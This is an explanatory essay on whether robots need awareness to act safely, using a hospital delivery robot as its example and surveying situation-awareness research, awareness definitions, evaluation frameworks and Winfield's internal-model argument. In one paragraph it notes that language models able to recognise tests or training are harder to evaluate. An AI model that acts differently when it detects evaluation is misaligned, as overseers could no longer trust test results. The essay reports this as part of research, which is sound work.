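# Do robots need awareness to act safely in risky, changing environments?

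## What the question asks

A mobile robot that carries meals and linen through a hospital shares its corridors with patients on crutches, visitors looking for the right ward and porters pushing beds. Its programmers can foresee much of what will happen there, such as people crossing in front of it, doors opening and trolleys being left against the wall. But they cannot list every combination of events. A child might run out from behind a trolley while a bed is coming round the corner and the floor is still wet from cleaning. No line of the programme deals with that particular case, but the robot must still do something.

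Roboticists disagree about what a robot needs to avoid hurting people in risky, changing environments. Some, including Alan Winfield of UWE Bristol, hold that it must be aware, in some sense, of its situation, itself and the effects of its actions. Others argue that a robot doesn't need awareness if it moves slowly, keeps its distance and stops in time. Some people also object to using the word "awareness" for robots and would reserve it for beings that have experiences.

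The engineering side of this dispute understands awareness as the abilities to register, keep and use information about the surroundings, oneself and other agents to guide action. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) gives a similar definition, which leaves open whether a machine could have experiences.

### Hazards, risks and ways of controlling a robot

A *hazard* is anything that could do harm, such as the robot's moving mass or the hot soup on its top shelf. *Risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A collision that knocks down a patient recovering from a hip operation may therefore carry much more risk than a wheel that brushes a visitor's shoe, even if the collision happens once in ten years and the brush happens once a week. Engineers call a robot safe when the remaining risk is low enough to accept, though harm is still possible, as it is with any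 machine that moves among people.

The *operating domain* is the range of conditions the robot was designed and approved for: indoor floors, walking pace, lights on, adults and children present. A *safe state* is a condition the robot can enter at any time without adding to the danger. For a delivery robot this is usually standing still, which makes its designers' task much easier than that of aircraft designers. But a robot that stops across the door of the resuscitation room does add to the danger.

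*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or calibrated a system and the conditions in which it is used. Suppose they trained the robot's person detector on pictures of people standing and walking. A patient lying on the floor after a fall would be unlike anyone in those pictures. Yet this case is within the robot's operating domain, because patients fall in hospitals. Approving a robot for a set of conditions therefore does not guarantee that its components can cope with all of them.

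Under *reactive control*, a robot chooses its actions from current sensor readings and does not predict their consequences. The hospital robot brakes only when its laser scanner detects something nearer than half a metre. An *internal model* is a representation inside the robot that it can use to predict the consequences of its actions. The model may cover the surroundings (a world model), the robot itself (a self-model) or both. With such a model, the robot could compute that its path and a walking visitor's will meet at the corner in two seconds, and slow down while the scanner still shows a clear floor.

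A robot can sense its own condition without having an internal model of itself. In the short essay *Robot know thyself* (Robohub, 2012), Winfield describes one robot that detects a low battery and goes to recharge, and another that detects a failing part and either compensates or shuts down safely. He grants both a low level of self-awareness but calls them "essentially reactive", because they respond to an internal change just as other robots respond to an obstacle. He places a robot at a higher level if it can run a model of itself in a simulation of its surroundings and test actions there before taking one.

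### Why the question can leave consciousness open

"Aware" suggests experience to most readers, but a philosophical distinction in Block's *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995) helps to separate the two. Block called consciousness a mongrel concept, one word that covers several different things. *Phenomenal consciousness* is experience, what it is like to see a red square or to be in pain. Block admitted that he could not define it without circularity and could only point to examples. A state has *access consciousness* if its content is available for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Block did not insist on speech, because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have such states.

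Block drew the distinction to attack an inference that bears closely on robots. People with damage to the primary visual cortex often have a blind area in their field of vision. If an experimenter flashes a line there and asks what they saw, they answer "nothing", but some of them can reliably guess whether the line was vertical or horizontal. They do not use this information unprompted. In an example that Block borrows, warning that it takes some poetic licence, a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. Several writers concluded that consciousness must be what allows information in the brain to guide rational action. John Searle reasoned similarly from epileptic patients who carried on walking, driving or playing the piano during a seizure, but in a routine and mechanical way. Because these patients had lost both consciousness and flexibility, he inferred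 that one function of consciousness is to make behaviour flexible. Applied to robots, this reasoning implies that only a conscious machine could deal with the unexpected.

Block replies that the blindsight patient lacks both kinds of consciousness of the line. The patient's inability to use the information is a failure of access. Blaming that failure on the missing experience requires a further argument, which the writers he criticises did not give. Block did not claim that such an argument must fail; missing experience might turn out to cause the missing access.

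One of Block's illustrations is a robot that performs the same computations as a person but whose silicon brain supports no experience. Block thought this conceivable and knew that many philosophers did not. Who is right makes little difference to the safety of people near the robot. If the robot is possible, it and a conscious twin would send the same commands to their motors and collide with the same people. If it is impossible because the right kind of processing always produces experience, engineers would still have to build and test that processing. A third possibility is that experience performs some function in human brains that nothing else can perform. Block thought nobody knew enough to judge this. Even then, the robot without experience would fail at something, and a test could look for that failure without a theory of experience.

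The question also doesn't require deciding whether a robot has access consciousness. Access in Block's sense is availability to a subject, a single "someone" who reasons and acts, which is one reason Meertens and colleagues don't equate it with awareness as they define it. For example, a delivery robot may have a safety circuit that cuts the motor power when the scanner detects a leg, while the navigation computer, which gets no signal from that circuit, keeps planning the route to the kitchen. Information about the leg has guided the robot's action, and the person at risk doesn't need to know whether that information was available to the robot as a subject.

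### Situation awareness

Researchers who study pilots had a working notion of awareness well before roboticists sought one. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied human performance in aviation, formulated *situation awareness* in 1988 and set out the full model in 1995. Her definition, which *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* describes as the most commonly cited, has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements within a given space and time. Level 2 is comprehending what those elements mean together. Level 3 is projecting their state in the near future.

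At the perception level, the robot in the hospital corridor detects an upright shape four metres ahead, moving left. At the comprehension level, it recognises a person with a walking frame, in a passage too narrow for the two of them. At the projection level, it predicts that in three seconds the person will be in the doorway it is heading for. Each level uses the results of the one below, so an error in perception carries through to comprehension and projection. *Analyzing Factors Influencing Situation Awareness in Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey that applies the scheme to self-driving cars, points out that a car's sensors can be deceived and that a false detection can trigger emergency braking. Even a good projection would then be wrong, because it would be based on an obstacle that is not there.

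*Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* reports that the cause insurance documents cite most often for human drivers' accidents is distraction or a failure to look, which is a Level 1 (perception) error. Robots do not get distracted as people do, so the finding does not transfer directly to them. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that perception is easier than prediction, or to assume which level matters most for safety.

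Endsley's third level, projection, also differs slightly from an internal model as defined above. Projection means predicting what the elements of the surroundings will do. An internal model must also predict what will happen if the robot takes a particular action, such as turning left or waiting. A robot could be good at predicting how pedestrians walk and still be unable to predict how they will react when it moves.

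In work on language models, the programs behind chatbots, "situational awareness" often has a different meaning. *Taken out of context* (2023), by Berglund and colleagues, applies the term to a model that has the information that it is a model and can tell whether it is in training, under test or in real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites the same definition. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns against confusing this ability with awareness as philosophers and psychologists discuss it. *AI Awareness* (2025) explains that the classical accounts describe an inner loop of perception, comprehension and projection, whereas studies of language models look at outcomes, such as whether a model can recognise an evaluation. The two notions can even have opposite consequences for safety work. Being able to recognise a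 walking frame does not make a delivery robot harder to test, but a language model that can recognise a test is harder to test, as *Taken out of context* points out.

### General intelligence and surroundings nobody can list

The hospital robot has one narrow job, yet its designers face a problem that also appears in definitions of general intelligence, roughly the ability to succeed at diverse goals under diverse conditions. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions from psychologists and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then made it mathematical. An agent, written π, takes in the whole history of its observations, rewards and past actions, and assigns a probability to each possible next action. An environment, written μ, takes in the same history and returns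 the next observation together with a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. How well the agent does in that environment is the total reward it can expect,

$$V_{\mu}^{\pi} = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward in round $i$ and the formula applies to environments that never pay out more than 1 in total. A generally intelligent agent is one that does well across many different μ.

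Their toy example shows how awareness can help. Somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many will land heads. A right guess wins both coins and a wrong one wins nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and the other two results a quarter of the time each, so the best fixed rule is "always guess one". If the coins are biased and land heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81 per cent of rounds and exactly one head in 18 per cent. The fixed rule then earns an average of 18 cents a round, while "always guess two" would earn 81. A player who keeps count of the results will find this out, and keeping count already involves registering, keeping and using information about the surroundings. In a single known environment, the designer can work out the best rule beforehand and build it in. Legg and Hutter's earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*,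 rules out this solution by describing intelligence as dealing with possibilities that "cannot be wholly anticipated".

In this way, generality raises the question of awareness but does not settle it. Legg and Hutter explicitly treat intelligence as an effect and prescribe no particular capacities for producing it. A machine that did well in enough environments would count as intelligent, whatever means it used.

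The coin game also leaves out two things that matter in a hospital. The first is harm, which lowers an agent's score only if the reward reflects it. A robot rewarded only for delivering trays could score well while knocking people over. The second is the danger of learning from mistakes. A wrong guess about the coins hurts no one, but a robot cannot safely learn by trial and error that a patient with a walking frame is slow to step aside. An internal model is attractive partly because those mistakes would happen in simulation.

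### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that robots need awareness to be safe has three versions of differing strength, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

The strongest version of the claim is that awareness is *necessary in principle*, meaning that no robot can be safe without it, whatever the robot is for. Only an argument or theorem about all possible robots could establish this. A single counterexample would refute it, and a robot that never leaves its charging dock is an obvious candidate.

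The claim that awareness is *necessary in practice* means that no robot can both be safe and do its job without it. The robot on the charging dock is no longer a counterexample, because it makes no deliveries. But whether the claim is true now depends on the job and the operating domain. A robot that halts whenever anything comes within two metres might complete its night round but never get down the corridor at noon. The relevant evidence is engineering practice and the record of robots in service, including the work they completed as well as the injuries they caused. If a simple reactive robot does its rounds for years and hurts nobody, the claim is false for that hospital but remains open for busier places.

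The most modest version holds that awareness is *useful* because it lowers risk. Winfield writes in his essay that a robot that can sense its own failing parts and respond to them is "a safer robot because of this self-awareness". This is plausible, but the essay offers no measurement. The natural test is to run the same robot in the same corridor with its internal model switched on and then off, and count the collisions. Such an experiment could show that the model is beneficial but not that it is necessary, because the robot may have been safe enough with the model off.

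If awareness is necessary in principle, it is also necessary in practice. But neither kind of necessity guarantees that awareness is useful by itself, because a robot may need other things too. For example, accurately predicting a collision does not help a robot whose brakes have failed.

The answer also depends on how little counts as awareness. A rubber bumper with a switch inside detects contact and stops the wheels, but it stores no information. If that counts, nearly every robot that works safely among people has some awareness, and the claim that robots need it is nearly true but also nearly trivial. If awareness requires an internal model of the robot and its surroundings, the claim could be false, because a slow, well-padded, purely reactive robot might act safely without one.

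## How awareness can be defined so that it can be engineered and tested

A thermostat uses the temperature of a room to switch the heating on or off. Few people would call it aware, but it fits a loose definition of awareness as using information to guide action. If it counts as aware, the claim that safe robots need awareness becomes trivial, just as it would if the rubber bumper counted. A definition can either exclude the thermostat or openly accept it as the lowest case and explain what the higher cases add. Arguments go wrong when a writer does neither and uses "aware" in one sense in the premise and another in the conclusion.

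Engineers who must build and approve a delivery robot need more than this from a definition. It should treat awareness as a matter of degree, because two robots are more likely to differ in what they notice than in whether they notice anything. It should specify what to measure, and the results should predict how the robot will perform in untested situations, since a hospital can't stage them all. It should also make no claims about conscious experience, because engineers can't wait for an agreed theory of consciousness before approving a robot.

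### The "Awareness Inside" programme

In June 2021 the European Innovation Council, a European Union funding body, invited researchers to propose concepts of awareness that apply to systems other than humans, together with a way to recognise or measure it. Applicants to this *EIC Pathfinder challenge*, titled "Awareness inside", also had to demonstrate that awareness made some technology markedly better, such as more reliable or higher-performing, and to develop a general approach to engineering it. The suggested applications included safer robots and self-driving cars.

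The call attributed the field's slow progress to the difficulty of agreeing on what it means to be aware. It added that a concept of consciousness centred on the individual human makes awareness hard to measure in anything else. But it also assumed that awareness is a prerequisite for understanding a situation in context and adapting one's actions to it. That is close to what the projects were supposed to find out, and nobody could check it without first agreeing on what awareness was.

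*Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024) describes what "awareness" means in each of the eight projects the council chose.

| Project | Main applications | What it means by awareness |
|---|---|---|
| SYMBIOTIK | Visual displays for urgent decisions | A latent property of a properly organised system |
| ASTOUND | A chatbot | Much the same as artificial consciousness: the ability to predict where one's own attention and that of others will turn next |
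| SymAware | Drones and self-driving vehicles | Tracking the current state, other agents' intentions, uncertainty and risk |
| CAVAA | Foraging robots, social robots, computer games, a health coach | The acuity with which a system experiences a scene built from perception, memory and inference |
| EMERGE | Robot swarms, modular soft robots, robots that work beside people | A group's joint representation of itself, its surroundings and its task, in several dimensions that come in degrees |
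| METATOOL | Robots that invent tools | Understanding sensor data in real time, with attention to one's own uncertainty |
| SUST(AI)N | Smart buildings | Self-monitoring by a network of devices that reasons about its own data and settings |
| VALAWAI | Medical protocols, social media, social robots | Representing a situation so as to reason about what to do and explain the choice |

As Della Santina and colleagues point out, these definitions range from EMERGE's, which directly opposes awareness to consciousness, to ASTOUND's, which treats the two as nearly the same. They differ just as much in how easily an engineer could use them. SymAware's four elements are easy to turn into tests for the hospital robot. For example, a tester can compare the intention the robot attributed to a visitor with where the visitor went. SYMBIOTIK defines awareness as a latent property, which gives the tester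 nothing to measure, and CAVAA's definition explicitly mentions experience. VALAWAI requires that the system can explain its choice, which would help an accident investigator but isn't needed for the robot to brake for a patient in the corridor.

Della Santina and colleagues also consider the dictionary definition of awareness as knowledge that something exists or understanding of a situation. They note that a drone that maps its surroundings may already be aware by this definition, but the definition provides no common way to discuss levels of awareness. They all believe that awareness would make machines more resilient and adaptable. However, they list whether it improves robots' performance as an open question, and their overview contains no measurements that would answer it.

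### Awareness as a model that gives valid answers in time

METATOOL's definition has the most explicit vocabulary. In *Towards a Theory of Awareness*, Sanz, Rodríguez and colleagues define awareness as "real-time understanding of sensory flows" and then define the terms in that phrase. They want a theory that covers animals and machines, can be refuted by evidence, and uses concepts that researchers can turn into measurable quantities.

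By their definitions, *sensing* is getting data about an object, such as laser reflections from a visitor's legs in the hospital corridor. *Perceiving* is integrating those data into a model by means of a partial model, which they call a *modelet*. Here the modelet represents a person at a certain spot, walking at a certain speed. The robot's full model combines many modelets, including those of the walls and the linen trolley. From this model the robot can infer that the visitor will reach the corner in two seconds, and the inference is *valid* if the visitor does. *Understanding* the visitor means having a modelet from which the robot can draw valid inferences. *Awareness* is doing this in real time, while the data are arriving, so a correct prediction that comes after a collision doesn't qualify. *Self-awareness* is doing the same with the robot's inner data, such as motor temperature.

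This definition is testable because a valid inference is one that matches the facts. It also allows for degrees, since a robot may draw valid inferences about some things and not others. Sanz and colleagues use the term *mission understanding* for the ability to draw the inferences a robot needs for its task. For example, a delivery robot needs to infer where a visitor is going, but not why she is in a hurry.

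They follow the biologist Francis Crick in using "awareness" and "consciousness" as synonyms, but they restrict their work to the handling of information and leave sentience to later research.

This definition requires a model, so a purely reactive robot is not aware, however well it behaves. If such a robot were safe, it would refute the claim that safe robots need awareness. Sanz and colleagues have not yet supplied the theory. They call the field pre-scientific and offer their definitions as a conceptual seed, without laws or experiments.

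### Levels and categories

Computer scientists faced a similar problem with cloud servers and camera networks, which must adapt to conditions their designers cannot foresee. In *Architectural Aspects of Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Computing Systems*, Lewis, Chandra and colleagues (2015) adapted five levels of self-awareness from the psychologist Ulric Neisser's account of human self-knowledge. They use "self-awareness" broadly, to cover both knowledge of what happens inside the system (*private* self-awareness) and knowledge of the outside world and the system's place in it (*public* self-awareness). The hospital robot's knowledge of an approaching visitor would be public self-awareness.

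A system at the lowest level, *stimulus awareness*, can respond to what is acting on it now but has no knowledge of past or future stimuli. A system with *interaction awareness* learns that its own actions cause reactions, for example that people step back when the robot begins to turn. *Time awareness* is knowledge of the past or likely future. *Goal awareness* requires that the robot itself, not just its designer, have access to its goals and be able to reason about them, as when it weighs a late meal against a blocked doorway. With *meta-self-awareness*, the robot can also assess and change how it exercises the other levels, perhaps by running a simpler tracking program when the corridor is empty at night.

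A rubber bumper with a switch seems to reach the lowest level, and so does a thermostat. *Synergizing Domain Expertise with Self-Awareness in Software Systems* (2020), which builds on the same scheme, makes stimulus awareness a prerequisite for all the other forms. The scheme therefore includes trivial cases, and the useful question is which of the higher levels a safe robot needs.

Lewis and colleagues hold that a system which has knowledge but cannot update it is not self-aware, because the knowledge is merely an expert's programming. They therefore define the scheme's higher levels by the knowledge that a system can *obtain*, whereas *The Handbook of Engineering Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Systems* (2014) defines interaction and time awareness by the knowledge that a system *has*. If technicians load a floor plan into the hospital robot, it has knowledge of the corridor. It can obtain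 such knowledge only if it can correct the plan after porters park a row of beds along one wall, an ability that matters more in a changing environment than the original plan does.

According to Lewis in *Self-aware Computing Systems*, the scattered research on the subject shares the hypothesis that self-aware systems are better at managing trade-offs between goals while they run, in complex and uncertain conditions. The hospital robot, for example, has to balance delivering meals on time against keeping a generous distance from patients. The hypothesis can be tested, but even if it is true, it doesn't follow that a robot must be self-aware to be safe.

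*AI Awareness* divides awareness into four categories by what it is about: metacognition (monitoring and regulating one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. It rates autonomous vehicles "High" on situational awareness and "No" on the other three. It gives flies the same ratings, except for a "Low" on social awareness.

The survey gives no test behind these ratings, and they are hard to reconcile with its own definitions. It says social awareness in machines includes reasoning about the presence and possible intentions of other agents, and a car does at least some of this when it predicts whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. The survey also classes safety awareness as a combination of metacognition and self-awareness. A car rated "No" on both should have no safety awareness, yet the survey says the car's situational awareness makes safe decisions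 easier. The "High" rating for situational awareness and the three "No" ratings are therefore weak evidence that a car can drive safely with situational awareness alone. The tests the survey reviews are all for language models, so they don't show whether a car can do this.

A method from aviation research is more useful for robots. Endsley interrupted simulated air battles and asked the participants for facts such as their heading, their altitude and details of the enemy. This technique, known as SAGAT, measures what a person knows at that moment, without waiting for the outcome of the battle. A tester could likewise pause a simulation of a robot in a corridor, read the robot's position estimates from its memory and compare them with the true positions in the simulator.

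### Abilities, dimensions and tests

Meertens and colleagues turn the problem around and begin with what an evaluation of awareness must be like. They set four requirements.

An evaluation of awareness must be sensitive to the domain, because no fixed set of tests suits both a delivery robot and a program that classifies medical images. It must be multidimensional, so that a strength in one area doesn't hide a weakness in another. It must also work at any scale. Ten delivery robots might together have enough information to tell which corridors are blocked, although no single robot does, and testing them one at a time would miss this. The evaluation must predict performance on tasks while generalising to abilities. For example, a robot that has carried soup from the kitchen to one ward a hundred times has succeeded at a task, but it may lack the ability to deliver soup to a ward it has never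 visited.

They define an ability as reliable success, not due to coincidence, at relevant tasks across a range of conditions. This separates what a system can do from what it happens to do on one occasion. A robot that tracks people well may fail because somebody has hung a coat over its scanner, and one that tracks them badly may complete its round because the corridor was empty.

They propose five dimensions, which they call provisional:

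- *Spatial awareness* concerns distance, direction and position.
- *Temporal awareness* concerns duration, order and change, and includes anticipating what comes next.
- *Self-awareness* is limited to the body: monitoring and responding to one's own physical state, including faults and damage.
- *Metacognitive awareness* is monitoring and regulating one's own processing, for instance by judging how confident to be or when to ask for more information.
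- *Agentive awareness* is identifying, evaluating and adjusting one's own actions in light of what the surroundings, one's own body and other agents allow.

The dimensions overlap in practice, since tracking a walking visitor takes both spatial and temporal awareness. Whether a machine counts as aware depends on the definition chosen. A car that detects a flat tyre and slows down has some self-awareness by this standard, whereas *AI Awareness* attributes none to autonomous vehicles.

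The evaluation starts with a dimension of awareness, then moves to the abilities that belong to it, the tasks that require those abilities, and the metrics for scoring the tasks. Meertens and colleagues adapted this method from Lee and colleagues, who assumed that a robot swarm had awareness and measured how that awareness affected performance. Meertens and colleagues use the method to test whether awareness is present at all. They ask for several tasks per ability because a robot can pass a single test through luck or narrow training. Suitable metrics include reliability over repeated trials, robustness to interference and flexibility in new conditions.

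They also distinguish two meanings of "aware". It can describe what a system is generally able to do (the *capacity* view, which they adopt) or its state at a particular moment (the *transient* view). The hospital robot may have the capacity to track people but fail to do so at five past twelve because steam from a food trolley has fogged its camera. Both matter for safety, because the hospital approves the robot based on its capacities, but the safety of the patient in front of it depends on its state at that moment. Engineers can deal with such lapses by adding a runtime monitor, which checks the robot while it works and triggers a fallback, such as slowing down, when a limit is crossed.

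Meertens and colleagues exclude the thermostat because it cannot adapt its response, generalise across conditions or combine the temperature with other information. The exact boundary is harder to place. A rubber bumper works in the dark, on wet floors and against every kind of obstacle, so it does generalise in a way, though it has no memory and doesn't combine what it senses with other information. Because adapting, generalising and combining information all come in degrees, awareness has no sharp lower boundary. This matters little if testers report scores, but it would matter if a regulator required robots to be "aware" without specifying how aware.

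They deliberately leave the concrete tasks and metrics to whoever applies the framework, because these would differ greatly between a warehouse robot and a surgical assistant. Their three example profiles, for a swarm of delivery robots, an agricultural gripper and a medical image classifier, are hypothetical. They have therefore not yet shown that the evaluation predicts performance, which is their fourth requirement.

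### An awareness profile for the corridor robot

The profile below is an example of how the framework could be applied to the hospital robot. The tests and thresholds are made up, and a real hospital would have to derive its own from the injuries it wants to prevent.

| Dimension | Ability | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Locating people, whatever their posture | Place mannequins standing, sitting in wheelchairs and lying down at 200 measured spots, half of them in night lighting | The robot detects all 200 and places at least 190 to within 20 cm |
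| Temporal | Predicting where a walking person will be | Have actors walk, limp and run through the corridor; at 200 random moments, compare the robot's two-second forecast with the actor's later position | At least 180 forecasts are right to within 75 cm |
| Bodily self | Noticing weak brakes | Reduce the braking force by 30 per cent in 60 of 120 runs, in random order | The robot reports a fault in at least 57 of those 60 runs and in at most 3 of the others |
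| Metacognitive | Recognising when its person detector may be wrong | Show it 300 scenes, 100 of them with sights missing from its training data, such as a patient under a blanket | It signals low confidence in at least 90 per cent of the scenes it gets wrong and at most 5 per cent of those it gets right |
| Agentive | Working out what each available action would lead to | Set up 50 encounters with an oncoming bed, 20 of them in an unfamiliar building; compare the clearance it predicts for waiting, reversing and passing with measurements | It ranks the three actions correctly in at least 47 encounters, including at least 18 in the unfamiliar building |

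The scores are not added into a total, because excellent eyesight doesn't make up for failing to notice that the brakes have failed. A higher score is also not always better. In a swarm experiment by Lee and colleagues, cited by Meertens and colleagues, the best-informed robots were not the most efficient. One test per dimension is also fewer than Meertens and colleagues' framework requires.

A pass would also prove less than it seems to. Suppose the robot detects all 200 mannequins. If it has a probability $p$ of missing each one, and the trials are independent, its chance of a perfect result is $(1-p)^{200}$. That chance drops to 5 per cent when

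$$(1-p)^{200} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx 0.015.$$

At 95 per cent confidence, the test rules out only miss rates above about 1.5 per cent. A robot with a miss rate just under that limit could fail to detect about six people a day if it met 400. To bring the limit down to one in a thousand, the testers would need roughly 3,000 trials without a miss. Even these figures are optimistic, because trials with mannequins in similar poses are not really independent.

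### Does "awareness" only rename perception, prediction and control?

A sceptical roboticist could argue that the left-hand column of the profile is unnecessary because the abilities already have names in robotics: person detection, motion forecasting, fault detection, uncertainty estimation and planning. On this view, calling them dimensions of awareness makes them sound more impressive without adding information.

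Meertens and colleagues defend the term "awareness" as a middle way between two approaches. Some researchers try to produce adaptive behaviour from simple reactive mechanisms, without cognitive concepts, while others aim to build machines that have experiences. Research on awareness studies how flexibly a system can use information about its own processing, other agents and possible actions. It also provides common terms for comparing very different machines. This is a fair defence of the word as a heading, but it does not show that the heading covers anything beyond the five familiar abilities.

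A better defence is based on how the abilities work together. Suppose the hospital robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and normally brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 75 centimetres. If wear reduces the braking force by 30 per cent, the distance grows to about 107 centimetres. The robot's fault detector correctly reports the weak brakes, and the robot accurately forecasts where people will walk. But the planner never receives the fault report and still allows 75 centimetres for stopping. This robot could pass both the bodily and the temporal test and still hit a patient because it brakes too late.

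Separate tests of perception, prediction and control would not reveal the missing connection. A tester would have to weaken the brakes and check that the robot starts braking about 32 centimetres earlier. If "awareness" means that information gained in one part of the system is available wherever it is relevant to action, the term directs attention to such tests. Two of the definitions support this reading. Sanz and colleagues require the robot to integrate its partial models, and Meertens and colleagues exclude a thermostat partly because it cannot combine information. Meertens and colleagues leave open how strongly the five dimensions depend on one another.

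Readers who still think the word "awareness" adds nothing can instead ask whether safe robots need forecasting, fault detection and a connection between the two. The same evidence would apply. The word may also lead people outside the field to expect too much of a robot. A patient who has heard that a robot is "aware" may step in front of it, too confident that it will stop in time. On the other hand, the European Innovation Council mentioned the argument that people will not accept robots as trustworthy partners unless they can ascribe some awareness to them.

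### Does the definition make the safety claim true automatically?

A more serious objection applies to definitions based on success. Suppose an engineer calls a robot aware if it reliably succeeds at the relevant tasks, and one of those tasks is getting down a corridor without hurting anyone. Every safe robot is then aware by definition, so no experiment could refute the claim that safe robots need awareness, and the hospital learns nothing from it. Meertens and colleagues' account is open to this objection because it defines abilities as reliable success.

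Explaining a robot's behaviour by its awareness can be circular. An engineer might say that the robot stopped because it was aware of the child, then cite the stop as evidence of that awareness. Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, note the same fault in the use of "intelligent" when people apply the label to a behaviour and then use it to explain that behaviour. *AI Awareness* gives a similar warning about attributing changes in behaviour to situational awareness.

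A definition can also prejudge the answer against robots. Humr and colleagues argue that autonomous systems cannot share situation awareness with people, partly because they cannot reason counterfactually, or about what would have happened otherwise. A robot that simulates actions and then rejects them may or may not be reasoning counterfactually, depending on how the term is defined. A definition that requires a human kind of understanding rules the robot out before anyone has tested it.

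If awareness and safety are measured separately, the claim that robots need awareness to act safely is testable rather than true by definition. Like SAGAT, the five tests in the illustrative profile compare what the robot registered or predicted with the actual situation. They don't count injuries, and collisions go into a separate record. A slow, padded robot could therefore fail all five tests and never hurt anyone. If it also delivered its meals on time in a busy hospital, it would disprove the claim that awareness is necessary in practice there.

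Awareness is hardest to separate from safety in the case of agentive awareness, which partly consists of choosing suitable actions. A test that gave points for choosing the safe action would count safety as part of awareness. The profile therefore scores the robot's predictions of clearance, not the action it eventually chooses.

Testers can also check whether the scores predict safety. They could score several robots in one hospital and use the results to forecast which will have the most near misses in another. If the scores were unrelated to the near misses, the definition would have failed as a guide to safety, even if its dimensions looked sensible.

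One objection is that this approach is behaviourist, because the tests measure what a robot does and not how it does it. Meertens and colleagues accept that their evaluation rests mainly on behaviour, but they present this as a choice of method, meant to avoid deciding beforehand which mechanisms a machine must have. They also see a place for experiments that switch particular abilities on and off to measure how much each contributes to performance.

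## The case that safe action requires an internal model

In a 2012 essay, Alan Winfield ranked robots that simulate their own actions above robots that merely respond to a low battery. He developed that idea into an argument about safety in *Robots with Internal Models* (2014), where he suggests that safe autonomous robots "may not be achievable at all without mechanisms for self-awareness". By self-awareness he means a practical ability that engineers could build with existing computers, sensors and motors. He largely sets aside whether such a robot would really be self-aware.

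Step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. In an open environment, such as a busy hospital corridor, designers cannot list every hazard beforehand.
2. The robot cannot discover the missing hazards by trial and error, because some errors injure people.
3. It must therefore predict what an action will lead to before it acts.
4. To do so, it needs a model of its surroundings and of itself.
5. A robot that uses such a model to choose its actions is, at least minimally, self-aware.

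### How well the steps hold together

Engineers usually start with a hazard analysis, trying to think of everything that could go wrong. Winfield's robot would do part of this analysis itself by simulating hazards as it meets them. He says this requires the robot to perceive the hazard and its model to be able to reproduce what happens when the robot encounters it. The robot will therefore miss a puddle that looks like dry floor, and it will misjudge a visible puddle if its simulator gives every floor the same grip. Its designers still have to foresee that floors can be slippery, but they no longer have to foresee every combination of circumstances, such as a child, a bed and a puddle together.

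The step to prediction is less secure, because a designer who cannot list the hazards may still be able to write a rule that covers them. A robot that stops whenever anything comes within a metre will stop for a suitcase, a crutch or a fallen ceiling tile, even if nobody listed them. Engineers can also let a robot make its mistakes before it reaches the hospital, by training it with mannequins or in a simulator. The trained robot may be purely reactive, with no internal model of its own, even though engineers used a model to make it safe.

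The argument therefore also needs the premise that no such rule would let the robot do its job. Even then, it supports only the claim that a model is necessary in practice. Winfield writes that safer robots for unpredictable environments require mechanisms for self-awareness, but he expresses confidence only that a robot with these mechanisms would be demonstrably safer than one without them, which would make them useful but not necessarily required.

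A robot that predicts has an internal model almost by definition, since an internal model is whatever the robot predicts from. It is harder to say how much that model must contain. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use "world model" for many things, including learned simulators and video generators, and a model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. A delivery robot's model of itself could be as small as two numbers, its width and its stopping distance.

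In Winfield's account, the internal model accounts for the "self" in "self-awareness", but whether using two numbers amounts to awareness depends on how the robot behaves. It must respond suitably to situations it wasn't programmed for and hasn't evolved or learned to handle. Its responses must also follow from what it perceives and from its assessment of what its own and others' actions would cause. Winfield calls such a robot only "minimally" self-aware, and he doesn't expect it to be sentient or to recognise itself in a mirror.

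### Trying out actions before taking them

The idea is older than mobile robots. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism might carry a small-scale model of the outside world and of its own possible actions, which would let it try out several actions and respond to future situations before they arose. Winfield adopts a similar description from the computer scientist John Holland, who wrote in 1992 that an internal model lets a system look ahead to the consequences of actions "without actually committing itself to those actions". Winfield calls a mechanism that does this a *consequence engine*.

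He also draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who arranged creatures in a "tower of generate-and-test" in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Creatures on every floor generate possible responses to the world, but they test them in different ways. *Darwinian* creatures cannot adapt as individuals. Mutation produces variants, and natural selection removes the bad ones. *Skinnerian* creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions physically and repeat the ones that bring a reward. *Popperian* creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first test actions in an internal model and discard the bad ones there.

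A Darwinian delivery robot would improve only because its makers scrapped the designs that ran people over. A Skinnerian one would learn not to run people over only after doing so. Only a Popperian robot could make its mistakes in an internal model, where they hurt nobody. The tower illustrates why trial and error is unacceptable, but it describes the evolution of intelligence, where the test is whether the creature itself survives. It doesn't show that a simple creature must be dangerous to others. A snail, for example, can't injure a patient by bumping into one, so it has no need to imagine the collision.

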